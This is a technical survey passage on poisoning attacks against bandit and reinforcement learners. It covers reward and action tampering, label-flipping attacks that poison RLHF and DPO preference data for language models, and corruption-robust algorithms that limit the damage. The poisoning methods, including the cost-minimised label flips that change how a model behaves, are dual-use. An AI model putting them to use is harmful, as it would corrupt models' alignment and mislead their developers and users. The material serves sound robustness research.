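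Hosseini and colleagues also attacked two public reward models, one that scores how attractive an image is and one that scores how well it matches its prompt. They compared five image generators on 30 prompts, and for about 80% of the prompts the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a separate test on synthetic data, random changes to the weights had almost no effect. The attack depends on knowing the order in which the bandit will see the images, and shuffling the first half of the stored data before the comparison made the attack much less successful.

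## How does an attacker poison reinforcement learning in an environment it does not know?

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation a learner faces, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The environment, called a Markov decision process, gives each action in each state an average reward and a set of probabilities for the next state. Learning usually takes place in episodes of $H$ steps. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the total reward a learner can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total if the learner takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. A bandit problem is a Markov decision process with one state and one step.

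In reinforcement learning, the attacker wants the victim to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ rather than pick a target arm. Against a bandit learner, the attacker only has to make the other arms' rewards look low. With states, an action with no immediate reward can still be best if it leads to a valuable state, so the attacker needs to know what happens after each action. Each corruption can also send the victim to different states, which changes what both observe from then on.

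### Replacing the victim's actions

Liu and Lai extended their attack on bandits to this setting in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker sees the states, actions and rewards, and its attack cost is again the number of actions it replaces.

An attacker that knows the environment could swap the best action and the target action whenever the victim picks either. The victim would learn to pick the target action, but the attacker would have to intervene in nearly every step, and the victim would still earn the best possible reward. As with bandits, it is cheaper to leave the target action alone and replace any other pick with the worst action, which here means the one with the lowest $Q_h^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)$. Every departure from the target policy then seems to lose at least

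$$\Delta_{\min} = \min_{h,s}\left(V_h^{\pi^\dagger}(s) - \min_a Q_h^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)\right).$$

If the victim's regret is at most $R_v(T)$ over $T$ steps, the victim departs from the target policy at most $R_v(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ times on average, by the same argument as for bandits. The attack requires $\Delta_{\min}$ to be positive, so the target action can't be the worst one in any state.

An attacker that doesn't know the environment has to learn which action is worst. This is a bandit problem in every state and step, but the result of trying an action depends on everything that happens afterwards. The attack, called LCB-H, works as follows:

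1. If the victim picks the target action, the attacker does nothing and gives the step a weight of 1.
2. If the victim picks another action, the attacker substitutes the target action with probability $1 - 1/H$ and gives the step a weight of $H/(H-1)$.
3. Otherwise, it substitutes the non-target action with the lowest lower confidence bound and gives the step a weight of 0.
4. After the episode, it goes back over every step. It multiplies the total reward from later steps by the product of their weights and adds the step's own reward. The average of these figures is its estimate of $Q_h^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)$.

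This weighting, called importance sampling, discards the later rewards of episodes that departed from the target policy and counts the remaining rewards more to compensate, so the estimate is correct on average. In a ten-step episode, the product of the later weights is at most $(10/9)^9$, or about 2.6. If the attacker used the worst action half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the product could reach 512, and a few episodes would dominate the estimate.

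The lower confidence bound after $n$ tries of an action is

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) - \big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{n}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $p$ sets the accepted chance of error. The factor in front of the square root allows for the variation in later rewards.

With probability at least $1-4p$, both the attack cost and the number of departures from the target policy are at most

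$$\frac{H\left(R_v(T) + 2H^2\sqrt{R_v(T)\log(1/p)}\right)}{\Delta_{\min}} + \frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}.$$

If the attacker knows the environment and always substitutes the worst action, the bound is the first term without the leading $H$. Not knowing the environment multiplies that term by $H$ and adds a learning term that grows as $\log T$. The factor of $H$ arises because LCB-H uses a bad action in only one of every $H$ interventions.

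Liu and Lai tested the attack on ten states arranged in a circle, with five actions that move the victim up to two places either way. The victims were three algorithms that use upper confidence bounds, each run for a billion episodes of ten steps. The attack cost grew logarithmically and nearly matched that of an attacker that knew the worst actions. However, both attackers used the worst actions in only one of every ten interventions, so the comparison leaves out the factor of $H$.

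The theorem can't explain these results. Average rewards in the test lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so $\Delta_{\min}$ was at most 0.6. Even at 0.6, the learning term is more than 12 billion, which exceeds the experiment's 10 billion steps.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the bound on $R_v(T)$ applies to the victim's dynamic regret, not just to its regret in a fixed environment. This is needed because the victim's environment changes as the attacker revises its estimate of which action is worst. For one of the victims, a Q-learning algorithm called UCB-H, Liu and Lai prove a logarithmic bound without this assumption, but it contains a factor of $H^{10}$.

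### Learning from one victim to attack the next

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that faces $L$ learners in turn, such as virtual assistants that each adapt to their own user. Each learner spends $T$ steps in the same environment. The attacker can change rewards by any amount, and it tries to minimize the size of the changes plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every step in which a learner departs from the target policy.

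An attacker with full knowledge would leave the target action's reward alone and lower that of any other action $a$ by

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = \left[Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ or 0, whichever is larger. The first two terms cancel any long-run advantage of $a$ over the target action. The last term makes the target policy better overall by at least $\varepsilon$. In it, $\mu(s)$ is the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that a learner would spend in $s$ if it picked $a$ there and followed the target policy elsewhere. A rarely visited state needs a larger change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the extra penalty is 0.02 in a state that takes up half the time and 1 in a state that takes up a hundredth of it.

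The attack, U2, gathers the missing knowledge from the first few learners. It replaces all their rewards with coin flips, so that every policy is equally good. A learner that is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy must then try every action in every state many times, because otherwise it would miss an action that was slightly better. The attacker records the true rewards and next states, works out which environments are consistent with this data, and chooses changes large enough to work in all of them. It stops exploring when these changes are certain to exceed $\Delta^*$ by no more than a chosen margin $m$.

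The attacker uses at most on the order of $\log L$ learners for exploration, so their share of the average cost vanishes as $L$ grows. For every later learner, the cost bound exceeds that of an attacker with full knowledge by at most $m$ for each step in which the learner departs from the target policy.

Exploration can still take a very long time, even in a small environment. Suppose there are 1,000 learners, two states and two actions, average rewards span a range of 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. With $m = 0.5$ and an overall confidence of 90%, the stopping rule requires more than 60 million observations of each action in each state, or at least 240 million steps of coin-flip rewards in total.

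### Attack cost as regret

Rakhsha and colleagues suggest treating the attack as a bandit problem. Each round is one learner's entire time in the environment. Each arm is a complete reward function, which gives a false reward for every action in every state, and the loss from an arm is the attack cost. The attacker's regret is its total attack cost minus the total if it had used the best single reward function on all the learners. Since every learner starts afresh, attacking one doesn't change how the next responds, so the attacker doesn't need policy regret.

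There are infinitely many arms, but they are closely related, so data from one learner can help the attacker predict the effect of reward functions it has never used. Rakhsha and colleagues propose this formulation for future work and don't give an algorithm.

In these terms, U2 is an explore-then-commit rule. With a fixed margin $m$, the bound on its excess cost grows linearly with the number of learners $L$, because each later learner can add a small excess. The attacker could make $m$ smaller when it expects more learners. Exploration then takes on the order of $\log L/m^2$ learners, and the later ones add an excess cost of order $mL$. Balancing the two gives regret of order $L^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the rate of explore-then-commit in ordinary bandits. An attacker that kept adjusting its reward function as it learned might do better.

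### Skipping the hardest part of learning

U2 doesn't work against a single learner, because it has nobody left to attack after exploring. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an attack that works on a single learner from the start. The attacker estimates average rewards but doesn't try to learn where actions lead.

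Whenever the victim departs from the target policy at step $h$, the attacker replaces its reward with

$$\underline{\mu}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - \varepsilon - (H-h)\left(\overline{\mu}_{\max} - \underline{\mu}_{\min}\right).$$

Here $\underline{\mu}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$ is the lower confidence bound on the target action's reward, $\overline{\mu}_{\max}$ is the highest upper bound on any reward and $\underline{\mu}_{\min}$ is the lowest lower bound. The last term is set for the worst case, in which the wrong action leads to the best possible future and the target action to the worst, so the penalty is large enough wherever the actions lead. For example, suppose an episode has ten steps, average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target action has an average reward of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At the first step, with nine steps left, the false reward is $0.5 - 0.1 - 9 = -8.6$.

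If the victim's regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the total change to the rewards is also of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $L$ learners, the total is about $L\sqrt{T}$, while Rangi and colleagues give about $T\log L + L\sqrt{T}$ for U2. With 1,000 learners and a million rounds each, ignoring constants, U2's exploration term, $T\log L$, would add about 7 million to a total of 1 million. However, the theorem relies on a regret guarantee that the victim has when there is no attack, and under attack the false rewards keep changing as the attacker's estimates improve. Liu and Lai needed an extra assumption about their victim to deal with similar changes.

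### When false rewards must look valid

As with bandits, a false reward as low as −8.6 may be impossible to deliver. Rangi and colleagues show that if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, some target policies are out of reach. Their example has two states, which can be thought of as rooms, and episodes of two steps. In each step the victim either stays where it is or moves to the other room, with these average rewards:

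| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room B | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy is to always stay. To keep its cost sublinear, the attacker may interfere only when the victim moves. A victim that starts in room A and stays twice earns 0.5 in total. If it instead moves to room B and then stays there, the attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but must leave the 0.6 for staying, so moving first still looks better to the victim.

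Replacing actions doesn't work either, because staying is the worst action in room A, and Liu and Lai's attack excludes that case. Making the victim stay whenever it tries to move only makes the two actions look equal, as with a bandit's worst arm. If the attacker lets it move, the victim earns 1.6.

The attack works if the attacker changes both the action and the reward. When the victim tries to move, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. The victim then expects $0 + 0.25$ from moving first and 0.5 from staying twice. In general, each departure from the target policy appears to lose exactly the reward of the target action and has no effect on later states, so the attacker doesn't have to learn anything about the environment. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $H$, the attack cost is at most of order $\sqrt{T}/\mu_{\min}$ for a victim whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$,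 where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest average reward of any target action.

Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can guarantee a lower rate against every such victim. One existing algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ when the attacker's total corruption is $C$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, the algorithm's regret stays sublinear, so the attacker can't force it to follow a bad policy in most episodes.

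### Which environments can be poisoned?

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker that changes only rewards can impose a given target policy at sublinear cost. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each action in each state. The average reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, and the next-state probabilities are also linear in the features.

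The test looks for false weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that make the gap $\epsilon$ as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is better in the long run than any other by at least $\epsilon$.
- The rewards of target actions in those states stay the same, so the attacker pays nothing while the victim obeys.
- The false weights are not too large, with $\|\theta_h^\dagger\| \le \sqrt{d}$.

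This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve if there are finitely many states and actions. By the theorem, a sublinear attack exists if and only if the largest possible gap, $\epsilon^*$, is positive. If $\epsilon^*$ is not positive, at least one standard algorithm with sublinear regret withstands every sublinear attack of this kind, even without special defences. Other algorithms might still be vulnerable.

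The two-room example can be either kind of environment, depending on its rewards. Suppose episodes can start in either room and false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. In Rangi and colleagues' version, staying twice in room A earns 0.5 and moving to room B earns at least 0.6, so $\epsilon^* = -0.1$ and the attack fails. If staying in room B earned 0.4 instead of 0.6, the attacker could reduce the value of moving to 0.4. Then $\epsilon^*$ would be $+0.1$, and a victim with sublinear regret would learn to stay.

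The original example is safe from attack only if both suppositions hold. If every episode started in room A, the target policy would never visit room B, so the attacker could also falsify the reward for staying there, and the example would become attackable. The limit on the rewards is also needed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the gap of −0.1 as a special case of their theorem, but the third condition restricts only the overall size of the weights. With a separate feature for each of the four combinations of room and action, that condition allows a false reward of −1 for moving, which would make the example attackable.

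Shared features can protect an environment from attack even when the attacker can give negative rewards. Suppose episodes last one step and start in one of two states. The target action has features $(1, 0)$ and a reward of 0.2 in the first state, and features $(0, 1)$ and a reward of 0.8 in the second. A rival action in the first state has features $(0.5, 0.5)$. The two target rewards fix both weights, so the rival's predicted reward is 0.5 whatever the attacker does, which is higher than the target's 0.2. A victim that fits one set of weights to all its data will receive many true rewards for the target actions, and these will outweigh a few false rewards for the rival.

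Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also propose an attack for an unknown environment. The attacker uses about $\sqrt{T}$ episodes to steer the victim towards the target policy and collect data, then switches to a fixed penalty for other actions. The attack cost is of order $T^{3/4}$, but only if several conditions hold, including that the first stage succeeds, the data cover the relevant states well enough and the victim is a particular kind of optimistic learner. If the procedure outputs that it can't attack, a different attack may still work.

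They tested the predictions on three simulated control tasks. Real tasks are rarely linear, so they trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. They then ran the attack that assumes full knowledge, for up to 20,000 episodes, on 100 sets of features predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be resistant for each task:

| Task | Behaviour the attacker wanted | Victim adopted it, when predicted vulnerable | Victim did not, when predicted resistant |
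|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Running backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Climbing the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Holding still at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were accurate, but they depend on the features used to describe the task. The same task tested as vulnerable with some features and resistant with others, so a developer can't conclude that a robot is safe just because one description of its environment passed the test. The test is also sensitive to noise near the boundary between vulnerable and resistant. In separate synthetic environments with gaps between −0.1 and 0.1, adding noise of 0.2 to the reward weights cut its accuracy to 60%, while accuracy stayed at 98% or more in clearer cases.

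### Poisoning a maze while learning it

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attacker that learns and attacks at the same time. The attacker can falsify both the reward and the next state that the victim observes. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it knows which states can follow each action and reports only those states, so that no single observation looks impossible.

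For each action in each state, the attacker keeps a false reward and a probability of replacing the observed next state with a random reachable one. It tries to keep both kinds of tampering small while making the target action better than the others by a chosen gap. After each batch of observations, it adjusts these values by gradient descent. Estimating the gradient directly would require two independent next states for the same action, but the attacker sees only one. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by nesting one optimisation problem inside another.

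The attack was tested on a maze in which the reward is −1 for each step, −5 for crossing a gray square and 10 for reaching the destination. The victim, a Q-learning algorithm, would normally go right from the starting square, but the attacker wanted it to go down and cross the gray squares. In five runs, the victim learned to go down, and on average its estimated value for that action was higher than for the alternatives by 1.0, the gap the attacker intended.

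The experiment made learning easy because the environment supplied an observation of every action in every square at each iteration. A real victim would see only the squares it visited, so the attacker would have much less data about the rest. The attack also raises the reward for the target action, going down, so it has to keep falsifying rewards after the victim has learned the target policy, and the total change grows linearly with time. Li and colleagues don't prove that the attack converges or bound its cost or regret.

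### Poisoning the preferences that train language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Someone who labels the comparisons can poison either method by reporting the wrong preference.

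The two attacks below use a fixed set of comparisons. The attacker knows the data and the features that describe the responses, and it plans all its false labels before training starts. It doesn't learn from feedback, so there is no regret to measure, and the question is how few labels it needs to flip.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an existing attack and look for one that has the same effect but flips fewer labels. If the features are fixed, the reward model depends on the labels only through weighted sums, one for each feature, so two sets of labels with the same sums produce the same reward model. Suppose there is one feature, and its value is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one by 1 in two comparisons and by 2 in a third. Flipping the third label then has the same effect as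 flipping the first two.

If the labels can take fractional values, finding the equivalent set that changes the labels least is a convex problem. The attacker then rounds the solution to actual labels. This is likely to reduce the changes needed when there are many more comparisons than features, because more combinations of labels then give the same sums. On synthetic data, the reduction appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

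Kusaka and colleagues applied this to an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's responses longer. They trained three language models on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 comparisons and HH-RLHF with 160,800:

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Increase in length: original attack | Increase in length: cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
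| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

On HH-RLHF, the largest reduction in the number of flips was from about 8,000 to 5,600. For Phi-3.5-mini, however, the attack used 30% fewer flips and lost half its effect, so each flip achieved less on average. The theory guarantees the same effect only if the features stay fixed and labels can be fractional, but DPO changed the whole model and the attacker had to round the labels. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

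Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, choose the flips directly. They study DPO for a simple class of models in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\psi^\top\theta}$, where $\psi$ is its list of features and $\theta$ contains the model's parameters. Flipping one label changes the gradient of the training loss by

$$v_i = \beta\left(\psi_{\text{preferred}} - \psi_{\text{rejected}}\right),$$

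where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. This change is the same whatever the current parameters are, so the attacker can add up the effects of different flips before training. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the parameters the attacker wants. Training will end at those parameters if the flips' changes add up to $-g^\dagger$.

Feature lists have length at most 1, so one flip can change the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Yang and colleagues also give stronger limits that account for how closely the changes align. Suppose that each flip changes the gradient by at most 1 and that the cosine of the angle between any two changes is at most 0.1 in absolute value. Ten flips can then change the gradient by at most $\sqrt{10 + 0.1 \times 90}$, or about 4.4, instead of 10. A developer who knows the features can use this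 limit to show that no ten flips could produce a particular target exactly.

Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues use two approximate methods. One searches a lattice of whole-number combinations, and the other, a greedy method, repeatedly picks the flip that best matches what remains of $-g^\dagger$. In a test with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both recovered all seven flips used to construct the target. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method 0.00014 seconds. The poisoned policy was about 0.224 away from the honestly trained one, while in the dataset's other runs the distance from the target was about 0.012. A solution was certain to exist in this test because the target was constructed from known flips, but an attacker that starts from a behaviour it wants has no guarantee that one exists.

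## What limits the damage a learning attacker can do?

A victim, even a fixed model, can limit the damage by slowing the attacker's learning. It can hide whether an attack worked, restrict queries or detect repeated attempts. If the victim itself learns from data, it can also use an algorithm that tolerates some corruption of that data.

### Weak and strong attackers

Guarantees for corruption-tolerant learners depend on the corruption budget $C$. Let $r_t(a)$ be the honest reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the reward after the attack. For a weak attacker, which acts before the victim picks, the budget limits

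$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)| \le C.$$

For a strong attacker, which sees the pick $a_t$ first, it limits

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\tilde r_t(a_t) - r_t(a_t)| \le C.$$

Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The attacker changes the good arm's reward to 0, so the victim can't tell the arms apart and picks at random. A weak attacker has to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, so its budget runs out after $C$ rounds and the victim loses about $0.9C$. A strong attacker uses its budget only when the victim picks the good arm, so the budget lasts about $10C$ rounds and the victim loses about $9C$.

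Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that this protection requires the victim to pick at random. If the victim follows a deterministic rule, a weak attacker can predict every pick and use its budget as efficiently as a strong one.

### Learners that run at different speeds

Successive Elimination permanently drops an arm once its record looks bad enough, so an attacker can eliminate the best arm by corrupting roughly the first $\log T$ rounds. If the attacker's budget $C$ is known, the victim can prevent this by adding $C/n$ to an arm's margin of uncertainty after trying it $n$ times, since the attacker can't shift an average of $n$ rewards by more than that. But the wider margin slows learning even if nobody attacks.

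Lykouris and colleagues designed an algorithm that doesn't need to know $C$. It runs about $\log T$ copies of Successive Elimination, each with its own records:

1. In each round, the victim chooses copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and gives any remaining probability to copy 1.
2. The chosen copy tries whichever of its remaining arms it has tried least, and only that copy records the reward.
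3. When a copy drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too.
4. If the chosen copy has no arms left, the victim uses an arm from the fastest copy that still has one.

If $C = 100$, the victim chooses copy 7 in about one round in 128, so on average that copy receives less than one unit of corruption. A slightly wider margin protects it. The attacker may cause the faster copies to drop the best arm, but copy 7 will eventually drop the bad arms, which makes the faster copies drop them too.

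The weakness of this scheme is that it can be slow to drop a bad arm. Copy 7 gathers evidence 128 times as slowly as a learner that records every round, and the faster copies can keep using the arm until copy 7 has enough evidence to rule it out. The corruption $C$ therefore multiplies the bound on the victim's regret, which is of order $KC\sum_a 1/\Delta(a)$, up to logarithmic factors.

### From a multiple of C to an added C

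Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned this multiple of $C$ into an added term. Their algorithm, BARBAR, divides the rounds into increasingly long epochs. In each epoch it tries an arm about $1/\hat\Delta^2$ times, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\hat\Delta$ is the arm's estimated gap from the epoch before. It never drops an arm for good, so an arm that the attacker has made look bad still gets a few tries in which to recover. Because each epoch relies only on the previous one, the effect of past corruption soon fades. The victim's regret is at most of order

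$$KC + \sum_a \frac{\log^2 T}{\Delta(a)}.$$

The factor of $K$ arises because the attacker can influence how long an epoch lasts. If it makes all the arms look equally good in one epoch, the next epoch lasts about $K$ times as long as it otherwise would, and the victim tries every arm equally often throughout. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the epoch lengths in advance and gives the spare rounds to the arm that looks best. This reduces the first term to $C$, as some earlier variants of BARBAR also did.

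Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, remove one of the logarithms. They analyse an existing algorithm, SAMBA, that keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts it slightly after each reward. Its next probabilities depend only on the current ones and the latest reward, so the effect of a false reward wears off in a number of rounds roughly proportional to its size. The regret is at most of order

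$$\frac{K\log T}{\Delta} + \frac{C}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap.

They call this asymptotically optimal, but that is true only if the gap is treated as a constant. With a gap of 0.1, the corruption term is ten times as large as Hu and Chen's. Ignoring constants, SAMBA has the better bound for two arms with this gap and a million rounds up to a budget of about 200. SAMBA's step size must also stay below a limit that depends on the gap, which the victim doesn't know. If the two best arms average 0.6 and 0.5, the limit is 0.2, and it shrinks towards zero as the averages get closer.

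No algorithm can reduce the corruption term below order $C$. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms, one that always gives reward 0 and one that always gives reward 1. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which uses $C$ of its budget on average. The arms look identical during these rounds, so the victim picks the wrong one half the time and loses about $C$ in reward.

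### What an additive bound means for the attacker

Against ordinary UCB, an attacker can do damage that grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, while the number of rounds it must corrupt grows only as $\log T$. The weak attacker of Xu and colleagues, for instance, reduced the victim's total reward by about 5,000 over 50,000 rounds by corrupting 100 of them.

With an additive bound, a budget of 100 can add no more than a fixed multiple of 100 to the victim's regret, however long the victim runs. To cause damage proportional to $T$, the attacker needs a budget proportional to $T$. The bound holds for every weak attacker, including one that knows everything about the victim except its random picks, so an attacker can't exceed it by learning better.

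In short runs, however, this protection can itself cause large losses. With the constants in the published algorithm and a 5% chance of error, BARBAR would try both arms in Xu and colleagues' example about 8,700 times each in its first epoch. The arms' mean rewards differ by only 0.1, so it would also use them equally often in the second epoch, which lasts beyond round 50,000. By that round, the victim would lose about 2,500 in reward without any attack, half of what UCB loses under attack. Hu and Chen's constants give the same result. These algorithms are worthwhile only if the victim runs for much longer or the constants can safely be much smaller.

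### When the attacker sees the pick

How well a victim can limit the damage from a strong attacker depends on whether it knows the attacker's budget $C$. Wang, Zuo and colleagues show that a victim that knows $C$ can limit its regret to order $\sum_a \log T/\Delta(a) + KC$ by widening its margins. The factor of $K$ is unavoidable, as the example with ten arms suggests. For a victim that doesn't know $C$, they give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, up to logarithmic factors. A budget of order $\sqrt T$ is then enough to cause damage linear in $T$.

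Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that such a weakness is inevitable. If a victim loses at most $R$ without an attack, a strong attacker with a budget of $2R$ can cause linear regret. The idea can be seen by comparing two environments:

- In the first, arm 1 is better than arm 2 by $\Delta$ and nobody attacks. The victim tries arm 2 at most $R/\Delta$ times, because each try loses $\Delta$.
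- In the second, arm 2 is better by $\Delta$, but the attacker lowers its reward by $2\Delta$ whenever the victim picks it. The victim sees the same rewards as in the first environment, so it still picks arm 2 at most $R/\Delta$ times.

The attack changes the rewards by at most $2\Delta \times R/\Delta = 2R$ in total, and the victim loses $\Delta$ in nearly every round. A weak attacker would have to lower arm 2's reward in every round to get the same effect.

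A victim can withstand a larger attack budget by preparing for an assumed budget $C_0$, but its regret is then of order $KC_0$ even without an attack. With $K = 10$ arms and a million rounds, preparing for a budget of 10,000 could lead to regret of about 100,000, ignoring constants.

### Reconciling the impossibility result

Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, consider victims that are unaware of the attack and have regret of order $\sqrt T$ without one. They prove that, for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order $T^{1/2+2\epsilon}$ can raise the regret to order $T^{1-\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the budget is about 16,000 and the regret about 250,000, ignoring constants. This seems to contradict the results for weak attackers, because the algorithms of Lykouris, Gupta and their colleagues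 don't know the budget either, and their regret stays sublinear when the budget is this small.

The two results differ in how they count regret:

| Work | Best arm's total uses | Victim's total uses |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Corrupted rewards | Corrupted rewards |
| Gupta and colleagues | True averages | True averages |
| Yang and colleagues | True rewards | Corrupted rewards |

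The apparent contradiction arises because Yang and colleagues' attacker is strong and sees each pick before it acts, while the other two works assume a weak attacker. Yang and colleagues give the same reason why their theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier algorithms. Using corrupted instead of true rewards for the victim's total can't explain the contradiction, because it changes the total by at most the budget. In the example, that would account for no more than 16,000 of the 250,000.

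The theorem is also consistent with Wang, Zuo and colleagues' algorithm for an unknown budget, which keeps regret sublinear only for budgets below order $\sqrt T$. Yang and colleagues' attacker always has a larger budget. The impossibility result therefore doesn't mean that a victim needs to know the budget to withstand every strong attacker.

Other claims do depend on how regret is counted. If both totals use corrupted rewards, EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt T$ at any level of corruption. In the example with swapped rewards, both arms appear to give a reward of 1 in half of the rounds, so picking at random has almost no regret by this count, although it loses about $C$ in true reward. For click fraud, the true rewards matter because a false click brings the advertiser no customer.

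### Exploiting rare choices

Strong attackers have an extra advantage against algorithms like EXP3, which divide each observed reward by the probability of picking that action. If the victim picks an action with probability 0.01, changing the observed reward by 1 shifts the victim's estimate by 100. A weak attacker gains nothing from this on average, because the victim sees the false reward only 1% of the time, but a strong attacker can wait until the victim picks the rare action before changing the reward.

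*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) limits this effect in linear bandits, where an action's reward is a weighted sum of its $d$ features. The weights may change from round to round, and the victim knows $C$. For each action, the algorithm caps how far one observation can shift the action's estimate, and the cap doesn't depend on how often the victim picks that action. With $K$ actions, the victim's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$, up to logarithmic factors.

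For general sets of actions, the bound is $d\sqrt T + dC$, compared with $\sqrt{d^3T} + dC$ in earlier work by Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues. With ten features and a million rounds, this reduces the first term from about 32,000 to 10,000. But the method isn't yet practical, because it has to approximate the set with a number of actions that grows exponentially with $d$. The corruption term, $dC$, can't be improved except by logarithmic factors, so a strong attacker can do more damage per unit of budget when there are more features.

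The table compares the main bounds, leaving out constants and, in the first and last two rows, logarithmic factors:

| Work | Attacker | Does the victim know $C$? | Victim's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Weak | No | $KC\sum_a 1/\Delta(a)$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weak | No | $KC + \sum_a \log^2 T/\Delta(a)$ |
| Hu and Chen | Weak | No | $C + \sum_a \log^2 T/\Delta(a)$ |
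| Liu, Wang and Fang | Weak | No | $C/\Delta + K\log T/\Delta$ |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Strong | Yes | $KC + \sum_a \log T/\Delta(a)$ |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Strong | No | $KC^2 + \sqrt{KT}$ |
| Di and Gu, linear bandits | Strong | Yes | $dC + \sqrt{dT\log K}$ |

### Hiding whether an attack worked

The other way to limit damage is to make the attacker's feedback less informative. Suppose that the victim reports whether each attempt succeeded, but reverses the report with probability $q$. A corruption that succeeds with probability $\mu$ then appears to succeed with probability

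$$(1-q)\mu + q(1-\mu) = q + (1-2q)\mu.$$

If each report is reversed with probability $q$, two corruptions whose success rates differ by $\Delta$ appear to differ by $(1-2q)\Delta$. With $q = 0.25$, every gap is half as large. The number of rounds needed to tell two corruptions apart grows as one over the square of the gap, so it quadruples. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, an attacker needs about 133 tries of each corruption to rank them correctly 95% of the time if the reports are accurate, and about 539 if a quarter of them are reversed at random.

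The effect is much larger when attacks rarely succeed. Distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 1% rate takes about 39 times as many tries as it would with accurate reports, because false reports outnumber real successes. For the corruption that succeeds 1% of the time, only about 3% of the reported successes are real.

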